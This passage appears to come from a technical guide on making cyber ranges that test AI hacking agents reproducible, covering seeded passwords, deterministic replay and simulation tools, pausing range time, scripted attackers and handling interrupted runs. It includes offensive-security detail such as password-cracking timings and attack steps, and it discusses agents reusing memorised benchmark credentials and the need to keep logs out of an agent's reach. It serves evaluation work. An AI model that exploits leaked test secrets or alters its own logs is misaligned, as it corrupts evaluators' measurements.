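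Newer Windows versions can generate passphrases instead. UT Austin's *What's New in Windows LAPS for 24H2 Operating Systems* gives the default as six capitalized words without separators. These passphrases avoid nearly all the characters that cause trouble in a shell, but evaluators should choose them only if the fictional company might have used them.

### Drawing values of equal difficulty

For the passwords and names that setup scripts create, evaluators can use a seed and restrict the possible values so that every draw is about equally hard:

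1. They record the seed and the version of the generator, then compute each value from the seed and a label such as "file server, backup account". If they instead take all the values from one random sequence, adding an account changes every password after it. The seed has to stay outside the range, because an agent that finds it along with the generator could calculate every password.
2. They give all possible passwords for an account the same length and the same kinds of characters, and take guessable ones from a narrow band of the list. Entries 1,000,000 to 1,100,000 of rockyou.txt take between 100 and 110 seconds at 10,000 guesses a second. A band near the top is safer if agents may use shorter lists.
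3. They replace names with others that reveal about as much. An agent looking for backups will notice a server called archive or records sooner than one called srv-7f3a. Names longer than 15 characters can cause conflicts, because older Windows protocols cut them short.
4. They build the range and check that the attack path still works, preferably with a solution script that has to find the passwords itself. They should also crack each guessable password once and record how long it takes.
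5. They give every model the same set of seeds.

Dreadnode's *DreadGOAD*, a modified version of GOAD, generates copies of the network with new names and the same attack paths. A separate command checks that the planted weaknesses are in place, but this doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit them in sequence. *Adversary Tactic Driven Scenario and Terrain Generation with Partial Infrastructure Specification* describes a way to check generated networks with attack graphs, which map the steps open to an attacker. These graphs can reveal a missing permission, but not a password that a shell has truncated.

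New names can change the difficulty without evaluators noticing. GOAD's users are named after *Game of Thrones* characters, and one published solution collects likely usernames from an online film database. Happe and Cito gave their agent a similar list. Evaluators who replace these names with ordinary ones need to provide another source of usernames, such as a staff page on the company's website.

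If a language model rewrites a memo for each seed, the backup server may appear in the first line of one version and the ninth paragraph of another. It's safer to keep the wording and position of that clue fixed and vary only the text around it.

### One fixed set or many

When every run uses the same fixed set of values, differences between models can't come from the passwords. Debugging is also simpler, because a logon that worked yesterday should work today. Dos Santos tested nine models on GOAD this way, running each three times. He restored the same snapshot between runs and started every model with the same published username and password.

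The models covered 96% to 100% of 14 attack categories when run with the full attack program that dos Santos built around them. The program required raw tool output as evidence for each finding. This output can prove that a password worked, but not whether the model discovered or remembered it. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that public targets may make agents look more capable for this reason. A fixed set of values can also be unusually easy or hard, and repeating the test with the same values won't reveal this.

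Fresh values for every run make memorized passwords useless and cover more of the situations an intruder might meet, but they don't hide the network's structure. A model that has memorized GOAD may still recognize a DreadGOAD copy by its three domains and the relationships between its accounts. Varying the layout as well would help. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) does this in a simulator, using permutations of the same configuration and networks of different sizes. On a real range, every new layout needs another full check. Even new passwords can introduce a fault that evaluators notice only after an expensive run.

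Several private sets of generated values are a good compromise for most tests. Evaluators could prepare twelve, check each thoroughly, and run every model once on each. This keeps the comparison between models fair, includes some variety, and lets evaluators reproduce any failure. They can also use the same sets for models they test months later.

The sets don't stay entirely private, however. When a model runs on its provider's servers, the agent sends every password it finds to those servers, and the transcripts might later end up in training data. Evaluators should therefore replace some of the sets periodically and compare scores on the old and new ones. Scores alone will rarely show whether a model was trained on the old sets, since reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90 runs in each group.

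Evaluators can detect memorized credentials with less work by searching the transcripts. They know every secret they have generated, so a program can look for any password that the agent used before it appeared in any output. An agent may guess a common password by chance, but not a long random one. If it tries a long random password from a retired set on a network that never contained it, the model has almost certainly memorized that password.

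## Making a whole range deterministic

Evaluators who fix the causes of variance one at a time will probably miss some. They could instead run the whole range on software that makes every machine behave exactly the same way on each run. Developers already use such software to reproduce bugs, but none of the tools below is ready to run a company's Windows network with a live agent inside it.

### What has to be identical

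Let sₙ be a computer's state after n instructions and xₙ the input it receives at that point. The next state depends only on these two:

sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ, xₙ)

If two runs start in the same state and get the same inputs after the same number of instructions, they go through the same states. Inputs include packets, keystrokes, clock readings, random numbers from the hardware, and interrupts, which are signals from devices such as a timer or network card that pause the processor's current work.

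A memory snapshot gives every run the same starting state. Identical timing is harder, because each input has to arrive at the same instruction in every run. Processors take slightly different amounts of time to execute the same instructions, so a timer set to one millisecond interrupts a program at a different place in each run, which can reverse the outcome of a race. If there are several processors, they also have to access shared memory in the same order, and ordinary hardware doesn't record that order.

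Most of the input to each machine in a range comes from the other machines. If the software controls every machine and every delay between them, the agent's actions are the only outside input.

### Recording a virtual machine and replaying it

Record and replay saves a run's unpredictable inputs and feeds them back later. QEMU's *Record/replay* describes how QEMU, an open-source machine emulator, does this. QEMU logs keyboard and mouse input, network packets and readings of the host's clock. It doesn't log disk reads or the results of instructions, because it can reproduce those from the starting state. A replay then goes through the same memory contents and device states as the original run.

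QEMU has to deliver each interrupt at the right instruction, so it counts instructions and derives the machine's clock from the count. According to QEMU's *TCG Instruction Counting*, instruction counting is incompatible with multi-threaded emulation. It also requires QEMU to translate the machine's instructions in software instead of running them directly on the physical processor. In *From time to time*, a 2025 KVM Forum talk, a Qualcomm engineer said that forcing all virtual processors onto one thread makes emulation drastically slower, and proposed giving each its own clock so that they can run in parallel. The proposed clock follows real time whenever all the processors are idle, so it wouldn't make a range repeatable by itself.

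A hypervisor can record a machine without slowing it much. It can identify the interrupted instruction by its address and the number of branches taken since the last interrupt, which processors can count in hardware. On single-processor Linux machines of the early 2000s, this kind of logging added at most 8% to running time, and a day of desktop use produced 0.2 GB of log.

### Why a live agent leaves the recording

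Suppose evaluators record a run in which the agent's twelfth command lists the folder "finance" on a file server. They then replay the server's recording and connect a new agent.

1. The new agent's first eleven commands happen to match the recorded ones, so the server's answers look right. But the server is answering the recorded packets, because QEMU disconnects the real network during a replay.
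2. The new agent's twelfth command asks for the folder "backups". The log contains only the request for "finance", so the server responds to that.
3. The evaluators could stop the replay here and let the server accept live packets. It would then answer correctly, but the rest of the log would no longer fit. The next recorded packet may acknowledge data the server never sent, and the next recorded interrupt belongs to a different sequence of instructions.
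4. The remainder is therefore an ordinary live run, with new timing and new random values.

Most agents would soon issue a command that differs from the recording. A model that repeats each recorded command with probability 0.9 has only a 12% chance of matching 20 in a row. Even then, its packets would have to arrive at the same points in the machines' instruction execution as in the recording.

A recording is more useful after the run. If an agent missed an open port, a reviewer can replay the firewall up to the moment of the scan and inspect the firewall's memory to find out why. Replay also reproduces successful race exploits because it interleaves the threads in the same order. The reviewer can switch to live execution at a chosen point to test what a second scan would have found, then return to the original recording by restarting the replay.

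### Deterministic execution

Deterministic execution replaces each unpredictable input with one calculated by a fixed rule. It doesn't need a recording, so it can produce repeatable results even for actions nobody has tried before.

*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski et al., 2020) describes DetTrace, a tool that makes Linux programs deterministic by intercepting system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. When a program requests the time, DetTrace returns a number based on how many times the program has already requested it. DetTrace also supplies random numbers from a seeded generator, sorts directory listings by name and lets processes make system calls one at a time in a repeatable order.

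In tests on 15,761 Debian packages that could be built normally, DetTrace built 12,130 identically twice. About 13% used features DetTrace doesn't support, and 10% exceeded the two-hour limit. Builds took 3.49 times as long on average because they make many system calls, while a compute-heavy bioinformatics workflow slowed by less than 2%.

DetTrace doesn't support network sockets, which rules out nearly every service in a range. It also can't intercept some processor instructions that give unpredictable results, so it reports that the processor lacks them. Normal programs then avoid these instructions, but Navarro Leija and colleagues note that a hostile program can execute them anyway. The agent's exploits in a range could therefore do the same.

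Hermit, a later tool from the same line of work, allows network connections within its container but guarantees identical executions only without external networking. Meta (2022) reported that Hermit ran more than 90% of the test programs the company tried. A seed controls the order in which threads run, so developers can try many orders and repeat any that causes a failure.

Meta's Hermit could help evaluators find startup races in their own Linux services. One of Meta's examples is a client that connects before its server is ready. Hermit writes each execution as a string such as AABBA, where each letter shows which thread ran next. It generates many strings, picks a passing and a failing one that are as similar as possible, and tests the strings between them until a passing and a failing string differ only by one swap of neighbouring events. It then reports where in the program those events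 occurred. However, Hermit is now in maintenance mode and doesn't support many system calls, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

### A deterministic hypervisor

Antithesis, a software-testing company, makes an entire virtual machine deterministic. Pshenichkin explains in *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* that the machine runs all the containers of the system being tested, so connections between them never leave the deterministic environment. Each virtual machine uses a single physical core, which avoids the problem of memory order between processors. The hypervisor answers every clock reading with a virtual time calculated from what the machine has executed so far.

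The developers wanted to base virtual time on the processor's count of completed instructions, but found the count was wrong about once in a trillion instructions. At three billion instructions a second, that is one error every five and a half minutes, or about 170 in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. Any of these errors could move an interrupt and change the rest of the run. The developers found workarounds, but they had to analyse about 50 GiB of logs from each 20-minute run to track down the remaining differences.

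Antithesis' current service runs Linux containers on a shared Linux kernel. It gives the machine 10 GB of memory by default and doesn't support nested hardware virtualization, so a Windows domain controller would have to run in a slow software emulator. The machine has no internet access, and Antithesis' *Overview* tells customers to package or imitate anything their system needs from outside.

Even with Windows support, running a whole range on a single core would be slow. If thirty Windows machines each keep a tenth of a core busy on average, they need three cores in total, so one core would take at least three hours to run each hour of range activity. At 4 GB each, the machines would also need 120 GB of memory.

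### Real programs on a simulated network

Shadow, an open-source simulator, runs real Linux programs but simulates the network between them and the passage of time. *Co-opting Linux Processes for High-Performance Network Simulation* (Jansen, Newsome and Wails, 2022) describes its current design. Shadow intercepts each program's system calls and answers them itself, using one seed for all randomness. It keeps future events, such as packet arrivals, in a queue ordered by simulated time.

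Shadow can still use several processors because it works in rounds. If a packet takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel between any two machines, nothing one machine sends can affect another for 50 milliseconds. Shadow can therefore simulate that period for all machines in parallel without changing the result.

A slow or busy host makes the simulation take longer but doesn't change what happens in it. In one of Jansen and colleagues' benchmarks, 1,000 programs exchanged messages for ten simulated seconds, which took about 34 real seconds in Shadow's faster configurations. On an ordinary emulated network, an overloaded host would have delayed or dropped packets instead.

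Shadow achieves determinism by replacing the Linux kernel with its own simplified version, so a kernel exploit has no real kernel to attack. It also treats the processor as infinitely fast, according to Shadow's *Limitations and workarounds*. Simulated time normally advances only while a program waits for something. A password search that takes 24 minutes on a real machine could therefore finish in no simulated time, and a login page would take equally long to reject real and invented usernames. A program that repeatedly checks the clock without waiting can stop the simulation. Shadow has options to get past such loops, but one uses a real timer, which makes the results nondeterministic again.

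A more complete simulation can include the operating system. *SimBricks* (Li, Li and Kaufmann, 2022) connected separate simulators of computers and network hardware, synchronized their clocks, and scaled to 1,000 simulated machines that each ran a full software stack including Linux. This is closer to a range than Shadow is, but simulating hardware in detail is generally much slower than running a virtual machine.

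| Tool | Windows machines | Several processors | Network connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU record and replay | Not documented | Emulated on one thread | Recorded, then replayed |
| DetTrace | No | Processes in parallel, threads in turn | No sockets |
| Hermit | No | Hermit chooses the order of threads | Inside the container only |
| Antithesis | No | One core per virtual machine | Inside the virtual machine only |
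| Shadow | No | Machines in parallel | Simulated |

QEMU's replay works below the operating system and supports the processor type that Windows uses, so it may well work with Windows, but evaluators would have to test this on their own images. Shadow officially supports only certain Linux distributions on x86-64 processors.

### Fixing when the agent's actions arrive

A deterministic range responds the same way to the same actions only if they arrive at the same times. Suppose an agent sends the same scan in two runs, but the model takes 12.31 seconds to reply in one and 12.34 in the other. The range will be executing a different instruction when the scan arrives, and the two runs can diverge from there.

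The range can prevent this by accepting commands only at fixed points in its own time. For example, after each command finishes, the range could run for exactly 15 more seconds of virtual time, then pause until the model replies. If the reply comes early, the range would hold it until the 15 seconds are over. The attacker's machine has to be part of the deterministic environment, because the timing of its packets also affects the result. The result then depends only on the starting state, the seed and the list of commands, so evaluators could reproduce a whole run from a text file of a few thousand commands, without calling the model.

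Determinism would help less when comparing two agents. Their runs match until the first different command, after which threads and packets may interleave differently even with the same seed. Seeded user activity and scheduled jobs still happen at the same times, but an ordinary range can provide that too. Evaluators would still need many seeds, for the same reason they need several memory snapshots.

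### Pausing the range while the model thinks

Evaluators can get part of this benefit on an ordinary Windows range by having the hypervisor pause all the virtual machines when a command finishes and resume them when the next one arrives. The machines still vary in small ways, but the speed of the model provider's servers no longer affects how much time passes in the range.

In the earlier example, an agent watching for a logon that happens every 15 minutes reached the server at minute 20, after 40 commands of 30 seconds each. If each command executes for only 5 seconds and the range pauses for the other 25, the agent always arrives after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Its five-minute watch then ends before the first logon, so it misses the logon in every run, however fast the provider responds.

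Pausing the range while the model thinks also removes time pressure that real intruders face. If the model's replies account for 80% of a 15.4-hour run, only about 3.1 hours pass in the range, so a ten-hour Kerberos ticket issued at the start never expires. An AI agent that thinks for an hour before each step would face no greater risk of discovery than one that acts immediately. Pausing makes attacks that rely on a nightly backup harder, because the chance that the run includes one falls from 64% to 13%. A background password search also stops whenever the model is thinking.

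A better rule is to charge the agent for its thinking at a fixed rate:

range time per command = execution time + output tokens / r

Here r is a chosen speed, such as 100 tokens a second. A reply of 1,500 tokens then always counts as 15 seconds, during which users, defenders and background jobs carry on. Long deliberation still uses up time, but a busy provider doesn't add to it. Evaluators have to choose r, and they should use the same value for every model unless they want speed to count as part of a model's ability.

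Pausing the range causes problems when part of the test follows an outside clock. Programs inside the virtual machines may detect the jump in time and reset their clocks to the present (see the section on clocks). The tunnel that carries the agent's commands may time out. A defender whose language model runs on a provider's servers keeps generating tokens while the network is paused, so it gains extra time unless the evaluators count its tokens as elapsed time too.

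The virtual machines also don't stop and resume at exactly the same moment. If one machine loses 20 milliseconds relative to the others at each pause, it falls 100 seconds behind after 5,000 commands. That is within the five-minute Kerberos tolerance but enough to make some one-time codes fail. Evaluators therefore need to keep synchronizing the clocks with a time source that pauses with the range.

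### Slowing or skipping time

Time dilation slows the range's clocks instead of stopping them. With a factor of ten, the hypervisor advances them one second for every ten real seconds. A model reply that takes 20 to 30 real seconds then takes 2 to 3 seconds of range time, so the maximum difference between two runs of 40 commands shrinks from 400 seconds to 40. A two-second stall on the host lasts 0.2 seconds of range time, too short to trigger a scanner's one-second timeout.

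But dilation only shrinks these differences and doesn't make the range deterministic. A tenfold slowdown also makes processors and networks appear ten times faster unless the evaluators limit them, and a Group Policy refresh due in 90 minutes takes 15 real hours to arrive. Every machine, including the attacker's, has to slow down by the same factor, or their clocks will quickly diverge.

Other systems skip idle time. Berg's *Linux “Time Travel” mode and network simulation* describes a mode that does this for a special Linux virtual machine, and Antithesis does it for its containers. In a range that could do this, an agent could wait for the nightly backup without using hours of real time. Simulated users and background jobs would limit the savings, since the range could skip only periods when no machine had anything to do.

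### Abstract simulators

Researchers who train attack and defence agents by trial and error often use simulators with no real machines, such as NetSecGame from the experiment on changed addresses. These simulators store the network as data, including which machines exist, which services they run and which credentials the agent has found. When the agent chooses an action like "exploit service", the program looks up the rule for that action, updates the data and returns the new state. Nothing else needs to happen between actions, so the time the agent takes to choose one doesn't affect the result.

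If an action succeeds only some of the time, the simulator can decide the outcome with a number from a seeded generator. The same seed and the same actions then always give the same result. An extra action can still shift all the later random numbers, just as an extra packet changes which packets netem drops. Designers can avoid this by calculating each number from the seed, the target and the number of previous attempts on it.

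Speed is the main reason to train on simulators. An agent that needs 100,000 practice attempts would spend about 176 years on a range if each took 15.4 hours, while a simulator can run an attempt in a fraction of a second.

Simulator runs repeat exactly because simulators omit most of the causes of variance in a range. For example, machines can't get their addresses late if there is no DHCP, and a cached lookup failure can't keep the agent from finding a server if there is no DNS cache. The agent also can't discover an attack that the designer didn't include, so it couldn't do the kind of original security research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

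A designer can add a rule to a simulator for late DNS records or busy servers, but must decide how often they occur and what they change. The kernel exploits that Zeng and colleagues tested worked half as often on busy machines as on idle ones. A simulator could include that difference only after someone had measured it on real kernels.

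## Measuring the range's own variance with a scripted attacker

Evaluators can measure the range's own variance by replacing the model with a scripted attacker that performs the same attack steps in every run. They reset the range before each run. Without model sampling, any differences between runs must come from the range, the script's tools, or the instruments that record the results. These runs need little beyond machine time because they don't use a model.

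A script and an agent react differently to the same network, so a script's variance doesn't measure the range's share of an agent's variance. In the earlier firewall example, a file-sharing port was closed in 10% of runs, which contributed 0.0144 to the variance of the agent's success. A script that needs the port fails whenever it is closed, so its results have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, about six times as much. A script that doesn't need the port shows no variance from this cause. Scripted runs can therefore show that the range varies, but evaluators need agent runs to measure how much that variation affects the agent's success.

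### Forty runs of the same attack

Uetz and colleagues ran such an experiment on SOCBED, their emulated company network with seeded simulated users. They wanted to know whether more detailed logging makes more steps of an attack detectable. The network had three Windows clients, a web and mail server, a Linux domain controller, a log server and two routers.

The researchers built the network on two laptops with 16 GB of memory each. They compared the default Windows logging with a fuller configuration that adds Sysmon, a Microsoft tool for recording system activity. Each laptop ran each configuration ten times, for 40 runs in total. In every run, the machines booted from the same snapshots, the attack began 15 minutes later, and the script paused for three minutes between steps.

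Two tools looked for the attack: Sigma, a public collection of rules for searching logs, and Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic. The table gives the average number of alerts each step caused, with nonzero standard deviations in parentheses.

| Attack step | Default, laptop 1 | Default, laptop 2 | Fuller, laptop 1 | Fuller, laptop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan and exploit web server | 124.4 (0.7) | 124.6 (0.7) | 124.1 (1.6) | 124.4 (0.5) |
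| 2. Send email with malware | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Open the attachment | 5.7 (0.5) | 5.9 (0.3) | 5.7 (0.5) | 5.9 (0.3) |
| 4. Capture the screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Collect cached credentials | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Search network, download files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Download a backdoor | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 8. Make the backdoor start automatically | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 9. Start the backdoor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
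| **Steps detected** | **4** | **4** | **6** | **6** |

The number of detected steps was the same in all 20 runs with each configuration. Only two of Suricata's rules produced varying numbers of alerts, one during the attack on the web server and the other just after the employee opened the attachment.

Uetz and colleagues repeated those two steps more times and found that the average number of alerts differed between the laptops for both rules (p = 0.0004 and p = 0.003). They suspect that small differences in performance made Suricata miss different numbers of packets, since it reported missing between 0.001% and 0.3% of them. If so, the attack may have run identically each time, and the variation came from Suricata's measurement.

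If all of one model's runs take place on one host laptop and all of another's on a second, evaluators can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the laptops. They should spread every model's runs across the laptops.

The Windows logs varied more than the alerts. With default logging, they contained 138 types of event, some of which were much more frequent in some runs than in others. There was no striking difference between the laptops. Three of the 20 most common types came from Windows Update, one of the causes mentioned earlier.

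### Why the number of detected steps stayed constant

A step counts as detected if it causes at least one alert. The web server attack caused about 124, so it was still detected when one or two were missing. For the attachment step, the averages and standard deviations imply that one alert appeared once instead of twice in three of ten runs on the first laptop and one of ten on the second. If detection had depended on that second alert, the step would have been missed in 30% of the first laptop's runs.

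The long pauses probably helped too. Suppose the time a step takes is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the next step needs its result. With a three-minute pause, the first step would practically always finish in time. With a 25-second pause, it would finish late in 16% of runs.

The number of detected steps is also a poor measure of whether the attack worked. Three steps never caused an alert, so the file search could have failed in some runs without changing the count. Evaluators who test attackers should instead have the script check the result of each step and record how long it took. Durations can show that a range is close to failing before any step fails.

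Forty runs without a change don't rule out rare faults either. A fault that changes the outcome in 7% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 40 runs. SOCBED's small network also had no Windows domain controller, so the experiment couldn't reveal faults specific to one. Uetz and colleagues have run more than a hundred emulated systems on a larger server, but the 40-run experiment covered only the small network.

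They recommend avoiding hosts that are short on resources or have background activity, and watching for performance problems during experiments. They also suggest keeping local copies of all software, because their automatic daily builds sometimes broke when download links changed. Without those copies, evaluators who rebuild a range years later may measure a different network.

### COHORT's assumption that replay is deterministic

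Some researchers assume that a scripted attack always gives the same result. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents propose defences for an emulated network and apply them to real firewall, router and switch software. Caldera, an open-source program from MITRE, then repeats a fixed attack. A defence counts as successful if a smaller share of the attack's steps work than before and two connectivity checks still pass.

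The researchers tested four attacks on three networks, with five repetitions of each combination. They state that Caldera's replay is deterministic for a fixed scenario and network state, and conclude that the spread across repetitions comes only from the language model. For that to be right, several conditions would have to hold:

- The "network state" would have to include everything that affects the attack. Frydman and colleagues define it as the configuration of the devices and hosts, which leaves out caches, background jobs and the load on the physical server.
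- Caldera would have to issue its commands at the same times in every run, or the differences would have to be harmless. The program it installs on a compromised machine contacts the server at intervals between a minimum and a maximum number of seconds, according to Caldera's *Basic Usage*. Setting both to the same value should remove most of this variation.
- No step could be close to its time limit, because a step that times out doesn't count as a success. All the networks ran on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors, and the largest had more than a dozen switches as well as several routers and firewalls.
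- The internet connectivity check would have to work every time, although it depends on a server outside the range.

The assumption is more plausible here than on a Windows range, because the attacked machines were Linux containers with no Windows domain. But even a small fault rate could affect the results. The two longest attacks have six steps before the connectivity checks. If each step failed by chance 1% of the time, at least one would fail in 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6% of replays, and the failure would usually be credited to the defence even if the defence had no effect. Frydman and colleagues report that network traffic filters, the least successful kind of defence, reduced the attack in 5.8% of attempts. A 1% chance of failure per step could explain most of this figure.

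However, chance failures couldn't explain the main result. The full system succeeded in 46.7% of attempts and a single agent in 10.7%, and network faults should affect both about equally.

The researchers could check the assumption with data they probably already have. They collected 1,782 attempts, and in the workflow they describe, each attempt begins by running the attack on the unprotected network. Within each scenario, the same steps should succeed every time. If 100 such replays all match, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 3% of replays would differ.

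### Judging the same work again

Evaluators can also save an agent's finished work and score it repeatedly. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a coding benchmark in which agents speed up 32 scientific programs. The benchmark has no network to attack, but the method also applies to ranges.

The score is the average share of running time saved, with zero for incorrect programs. Three independent runs of GPT-6 Astra had a standard deviation of 2.48 percentage points. The researchers then judged each of the 96 finished programs twice more without calling the model, and the score varied with a standard deviation of 1.45 points. The ratio of the variances is

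(1.45 / 2.48)² ≈ 0.34

so measurement accounts for about a third of the variance between runs. But the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.07 to 3.30, so the data fit anything from a small share to the whole variance. For another model, Hy4-Preview, the same calculation gives about an eighth.

The interval is wide mainly because there were only three independent runs. For normally distributed results, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n runs is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 50% for three runs, 24% for ten and 10% for 51. It is practical to repeat a scripted run 50 times, but often not a long agent run.

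Most programs' speeds varied by only about 3%. The larger changes came from programs near a pass mark. Across both models, 10 of 173 programs passed one judgment and failed the other. For seven of them, the numerical error was just within the permitted limit in one judgment and just over it in the other. The other three failed to run in one of the judgments. Many tasks also use new test inputs for each judgment, which adds to the variation.

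The remaining two thirds of the variance don't come entirely from the model. While an agent works, it tests its programs on a machine whose speed also varies, and a misleading measurement can change what it tries next. Rejudging the finished program can't measure this effect. On a range, rerunning an agent's final exploit has the same limitation, because it doesn't repeat the scans and failed logons that led the agent to choose that exploit.

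### Runs that faults cut short

Infrastructure faults sometimes end a run before the agent succeeds or uses up its budget. Evaluators can count the run as a failure, drop it or repeat it, and the choice can change the result considerably.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 8 of 10 runs with Claude Opus 4.5 on Hack The Box's Dante network ended with at most one of 27 flags because the connection dropped or a tool hung. The paper reports the best run, which captured 8 flags. The average of the two uninterrupted runs is between 4 and 8, depending on the other run, while the average of all ten is at most 2.4. The platform doesn't let researchers inspect its machines or collect their system logs, so the cause of such faults is hard to find.

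Tung, Shi and colleagues had a similar problem in *AEGIS* (2026), on a 46-machine network from a Singaporean cyber defence exercise. They ran two attack tools, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times each, until infrastructure problems stopped each run after 2 to 5.5 hours. Neither tool moved from its first foothold to another machine. Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives a success rate of 0 out of 6, but excluding them leaves no runs, so the data show only that the tools didn't get further in the time they had.

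One of the tools also lost its connection to a compromised machine eight times. Tung and colleagues blame the agent, because a skilled human would have made the connection more stable before continuing. That is a fair way to judge skill, but evaluators should also record how often connections drop, because an agent that happens to lose none doesn't need this skill.

Suppose half of an agent's runs would succeed after 5 hours and the other half would fail at a 20-hour limit. If faults stop 3% of the remaining runs every hour, 86% of the would-be successes finish but only 54% of the would-be failures do.

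| Treatment of interrupted runs | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 43% |
| Drop them | 61% |
| Repeat until a run finishes | 61% |
| True rate without faults | 50% |

Repeating the interrupted runs restores the sample size but leaves the bias, because short runs are still more likely to finish. Evaluators can avoid the bias by estimating success over time, counting each interrupted run only up to the interruption. In the example, half of the runs still active at hour five succeed, which gives the correct 50%. This works only if faults are unrelated to how well the agent is doing. If an agent crashes the network by scanning too fast, that run should count as a failure.

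Evaluators should therefore decide how to handle failed runs before they see the results. Liu and colleagues replace each run stopped by an infrastructure or model-provider failure with a new run chosen in advance, and keep the new result whatever it is. They still score failures that the agent caused, such as running out of memory. The provider's safety system stopped three of their Claude Opus 5.5 runs, and the model's score depends on how those runs are treated. It is 59.4% if they count as failures and 65.6% if those tasks are excluded, and it would be 65.2% if Claude Sonnet 5.5's results were used for the missing runs.

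How missing runs are counted matters less when there are few of them. AISI reports Zero Energy results for completed runs only, and counting GPT-6 Astra's one lost run as a failure would lower its success rate from 100% to 92%.

### What a fixed script can miss

A script with fixed pauses reaches each machine at nearly the same time in every run. An agent that thinks longer or takes a different route may arrive at a time the scripted runs never cover. In the earlier example of an account that logs on every 15 minutes, a script might catch the logon in every run, while an agent arriving five minutes later would miss it. The scripted runs would show no variance, even though the timing matters a great deal.

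SOCBED's 15-minute wait similarly gives startup problems time to clear up. An agent that starts as soon as the range passes its readiness checks may still encounter those problems.

Evaluators can vary the script's pauses with a seed, preferably using delays from real agent transcripts. If the script succeeds with long pauses but sometimes fails with short ones, the range has a timing problem that the original script would have missed. Several scripts with different routes cover more of the network. In a range without a planted path, like Zero Energy, evaluators can make a script from a successful agent's commands.

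Scripts can also exaggerate the effect of a fault because they don't adapt. An agent may retry a failed logon or find another way in, while a simple script stops. Adding a few retries to the script makes the comparison fairer.

To measure the range's effect on the agent itself, evaluators can start several agent runs from each of several saved range states. With k runs per state,

range variance ≈ variance of the state averages − (variance within states) / k

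The subtraction removes the variance that comes from averaging only a few runs in each state. With the earlier variances of 0.09 between states and 0.15 within them, and three runs per state, the variance of the averages should be about 0.09 + 0.15/3 = 0.14. Subtracting 0.15/3 = 0.05 leaves the between-state variance of 0.09.

This method measures only differences already present when the run starts. Later differences, such as a stall on the host, count as variance within a state. The method is also expensive. Twelve runs, three from each of four states, would come to about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy and still give only a rough estimate. Evaluators can use scripted runs first to find which differences are worth testing.

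### What to log in each run

Good logs let evaluators trace a difference between two runs to its cause.

| What to log | What it can explain |
|---|---|
| Software versions, snapshot, seeds and physical host | Runs that started from different conditions |
| When each service became ready, and firewall profiles | A port that was closed |
| Clock differences between machines | A failed logon or an expired ticket |
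| Address assignments and DNS answers | A server the agent couldn't find |
| Processor waits, memory shortages and lost packets | A timeout or an incomplete scan |
| Scheduled jobs, user logons, crashes and restarts | Missing credentials or an interrupted attack |
| When each command arrived, started and ended | Whether the model or the range was slow |
| How the run ended, and any fault | Whether the run should count |

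The logs should use timestamps from one clock outside the range, because clocks inside it can jump. Evaluators should store the logs where the agent can't read or change them. They should also record how many packets the monitoring tools missed, because otherwise a missing alert could look like a missing attack step.

Logging can slow the machines, so evaluators should run the script with logging on and with it off. In SOCBED, the fuller logging configuration added alerts from the Windows logs but didn't appear to affect the network alerts.

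Even on a well-controlled range, two runs will differ in thousands of harmless details. Evaluators should start from the point where the agent's progress first diverged and look for differences that could have affected that step. They can then test a suspected cause by recreating it. If one run failed after a DNS server cached a failed lookup of the target server's name, they can recreate the cached failure and run the script ten times with it and ten times without it. If the script finds the target server equally often in both cases, the cached failure probably wasn't the cause, unless the agent depended on the name in a way the script doesn't.
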